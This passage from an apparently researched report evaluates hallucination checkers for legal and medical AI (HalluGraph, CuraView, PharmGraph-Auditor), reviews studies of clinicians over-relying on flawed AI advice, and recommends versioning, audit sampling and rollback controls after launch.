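EG = answer entities found in the sources or question / all answer entities

RP = answer relations supported by the sources or question / all answer relations

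The final score is roughly 0.7 · EG + 0.3 · RP. Answers with low scores either go back for another search or go to a person.

HalluGraph distinguished faithful answers from hallucinated ones with an AUC of 0.94 on questions about commercial leases and 0.84 on questions about appeal judgments, an average of 0.89. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen faithful answer scores higher than a randomly chosen hallucinated one, so chance is 0.5. A text-based checker that tests whether one passage implies another scored 0.92 on leases and 0.69 on judgments, so the graph helped much more with judgments.

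Most of HalluGraph's performance came from matching names and other entities. Entities alone gave an AUC of 0.87, relations alone gave 0.65, and the combination gave 0.89. This reliance on entities is a weakness when an answer has the right names in the wrong roles. Suppose an answer about a lease contains four relations, and one wrongly makes the tenant responsible for repairs that the landlord must carry out. Every name appears in the lease, so entity grounding (EG) is 1. Three of the four relations are correct, so relation preservation (RP) is 0.75. The final score is still 0.925.

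The test probably favoured this method, because the researchers created many of the hallucinations by swapping names, such as one company for another. On a benchmark of short general-knowledge texts, which contain few entities, the AUC was only 0.42. A law firm also can't work out from an AUC how many false alarms to expect at the threshold it chooses.

*CuraView* checks hospital discharge summaries against a graph of the patient's own records. In a test on 1,103 sentences from 50 patients, its best model caught 90.9% of the sentences that contradicted the records, and 76.5% of its contradiction flags were correct. Performance varied greatly by type of error, with an F1 of 0.59 for medication errors, 0.15 for reversed negations and 0.11 for invented facts.

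The developers used a language model to plant these errors, and real ones may follow a different pattern. In summaries written by the medical model Meditron-7B, CuraView flagged 45 of 154 sentences, 38 of them as invented facts. No doctor checked the flags independently, so some may be false alarms. If most are right, Meditron-7B's errors were mainly invented facts, the type CuraView had been worst at detecting.

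CuraView's graph may explain only a small part of its advantage over checkers without one. Its best model scored an F1 of 0.823 on all errors, compared with 0.639 and 0.631 for two checkers without a graph. But the developers had trained that model for the task, while the other checkers used the general model Qwen3-Plus. With Qwen3-Plus, CuraView scored 0.658, so the graph may have added only about 0.02 to 0.03.

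*A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes PharmGraph-Auditor, a system for checking prescriptions. It stores numerical rules, such as dose limits, in ordinary database tables and relations between drugs in a graph, so a dose threshold doesn't have to be forced into a bare triple. The researchers tested it on 100 hospital patients' prescriptions, checking five types of risk for each, which gave 500 checks and 37 problems. The counts below follow from the percentages they report.

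| Reviewer | Problems found (of 37) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Senior pharmacist, from memory | 17 | 0 |
| Hospital's older rule-based software | 25 | 23 |
| PharmGraph-Auditor | 26 | 9 |

PharmGraph-Auditor found only one more problem than the older software, but it raised far fewer false alarms. Pharmacists who see too many false alarms may start to ignore the real ones. PharmGraph-Auditor still missed 11 problems, and because the test included so few problems, the 95% interval for the share it catches is wide, from about 54% to 83%.

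A pharmacist working from memory missed more than half of the problems, which is a good argument for adding the software as a second check even if it makes more than one error in 1,000. The argument is much weaker if the hospital plans to cut back the pharmacist's review, because the software's misses would then reach patients.

### When the checker shares the graph

The senior pharmacist produced the reference answers for PharmGraph-Auditor's test in a second review, using information retrieved from the system's own knowledge base. If that knowledge base lacked a contraindication, the pharmacist and the software could both miss it, and the test would count the missing warning as correct. Such gaps are plausible, because in a separate test of extraction the method missed about 14% to 15% of the facts that a pharmacist had extracted by hand.

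The same problem arises when a checker relies on the graph used to generate the answer. If the triple on diuretics lacks its exception for gout, a checker that consults it will rate the unsafe advice as well supported.

Suppose that a system makes errors in 2% of its answers and that a checker catches 90% of errors. If the checker catches graph errors as often as others, 0.2% of answers remain wrong. But if half of the errors come from the graph, and the checker shares that graph and catches none of them, the figure is 1.1%:

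1% + (1% × 0.1) = 1.1%

A separate graph can fail too. When *CuraView* improved its instructions for building patient graphs, entity accuracy rose from 42% to 91%, and F1 for detecting errors rose from 0.553 to 0.791.

A checker that uses the same graph as the model can still catch mistakes the model makes when writing the answer. To catch errors in the graph itself, the checker needs other evidence, such as the original passages found by a separate text search, or a drug-interaction database that another organisation maintains. Testers can measure how much the checker still depends on the graph by planting wrong triples in a copy of the graph and counting how many of the resulting errors the checker catches.

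### How often people accept wrong advice

Many developers and regulators rely on a professional to catch any remaining errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with CORA, a text-retrieval system for skin diseases. Forty-six doctors each answered 16 questions, saw CORA's answers with their source passages, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

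The average obscures a serious problem in the 48 decisions where the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions (92%) when they thought that none of the passages supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when they thought that at least one did.

These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Difficult questions may have made doctors less sure of themselves and made weak passages look convincing. The researchers also hid the names of the sources, which doctors would normally see. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a link to a passage makes an answer safe. A passage can be about the right disease without proving the answer, and the doctors often failed to notice this.

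A randomised trial gives stronger evidence that wrong advice causes errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. All could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations on six written cases, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of the doctors consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors offered unaltered advice named the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those offered the partly flawed advice. If the whole drop came from the three cases with flawed advice, accuracy on those was about 62%.

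Experience only partly protects users from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an earlier study of 27 radiologists reading mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

Lower figures can mislead when they also count cases where the AI's advice was right. In the pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, but the 560 include such cases. Calculated the same way, the rate in Chanda and colleagues' study would be only 17 of 736 (2.3%), although doctors gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases (35%) where they had initially been right and the advice was wrong. A safety case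 should report the rate for cases of this last kind only.

The legal evidence consists mainly of reported failures, which do not show how often failures occur. Liu and colleagues found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number has grown each year. Federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey also had to withdraw rulings that contained invented quotations and other errors, according to the R Street Institute, a US think tank.

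Lawyers can easily catch a fabricated case by looking it up, but they have to read a real case to discover that it does not support the principle it is cited for. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reported that the AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis often make this second kind of error. Encountering fabricated citations may encourage checking. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, law students who had encountered several rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had encountered none.

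The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that overreliance seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. A hospital or court therefore needs to test its own reviewers, using simulated cases so that no patient or defendant is at risk. If reviewers catch all of 29 independent planted errors, that supports a claim that they catch at least 90%. The planted errors should include answers accompanied by relevant passages that don't prove them, since reviewers seem most likely to accept those. Asking reviewers to record their own answer first may help, but the doctors in the CORA study did this and many still deferred to the system.

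### Controls after launch

Each claim should link to its source passage, with the document's date and version. PharmGraph-Auditor stores the exact source text with every fact, so a pharmacist can check whether the fact omits a condition. It also reports missing patient data instead of assuming a value, for example when a dose depends on kidney function and the record contains no kidney test.

Evaluating a system that can abstain requires measuring both the accuracy of its answers and the share of questions it answers. CORA retrieved evidence it classified as sufficient for only 45.5% of the exam questions in its main benchmark, and Chanda and colleagues compared models only on those questions. A hospital would also need to know what the system does with the other questions. A model's own confidence is a poor basis for abstaining. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, Meta AI often applied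 contract law as it stood before an amendment, yet rated its confidence at 9.1 out of 10 on average.

The organisation should give every release of the graph, documents, model and instructions a version number, and record these numbers with each answer. When a guideline or statute changes, it should retest three groups of questions:

- questions that depend on the changed text
- questions about earlier dates, for which the old text still applies
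- a fixed set of unrelated questions, to catch accidental damage

China's change to the age of criminal responsibility, for example, calls for test questions about killings committed before and after it took effect. New triples also need their own audit, as the update to Hu and colleagues' diabetes graph showed.

An incident log should include the question, the retrieved triples and passages, the answer, the version numbers and what the reviewer did. If someone later finds a wrong triple, staff can search the log for every answer that used it and contact the doctors or lawyers concerned. This is an advantage of a graph, provided that the system records its evidence.

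Incident reports include only the errors that somebody noticed, so experts should also check a random sample of answers. Checking 60 a week gives about 3,000 a year, enough to support an upper bound of 0.1% on the error rate if they find no errors and the system stays much the same. Most tests in the medical literature are offline, and law also lacks evidence from actual use. Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) finds that deployment of AI in the UK justice system is outpacing independent evidence of its effects. Courts could help close this gap by publishing the results of their own samples.

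If an update causes harmful errors, the organisation should be able to return to the previous version of the graph quickly. But that version may lack a new drug warning or contain a provision that the legislature has since repealed, so staff need a list of urgent corrections to apply to any version they restore. If they can't apply these corrections, it is safer to switch off answers on the affected topics and send users to the current official documents.
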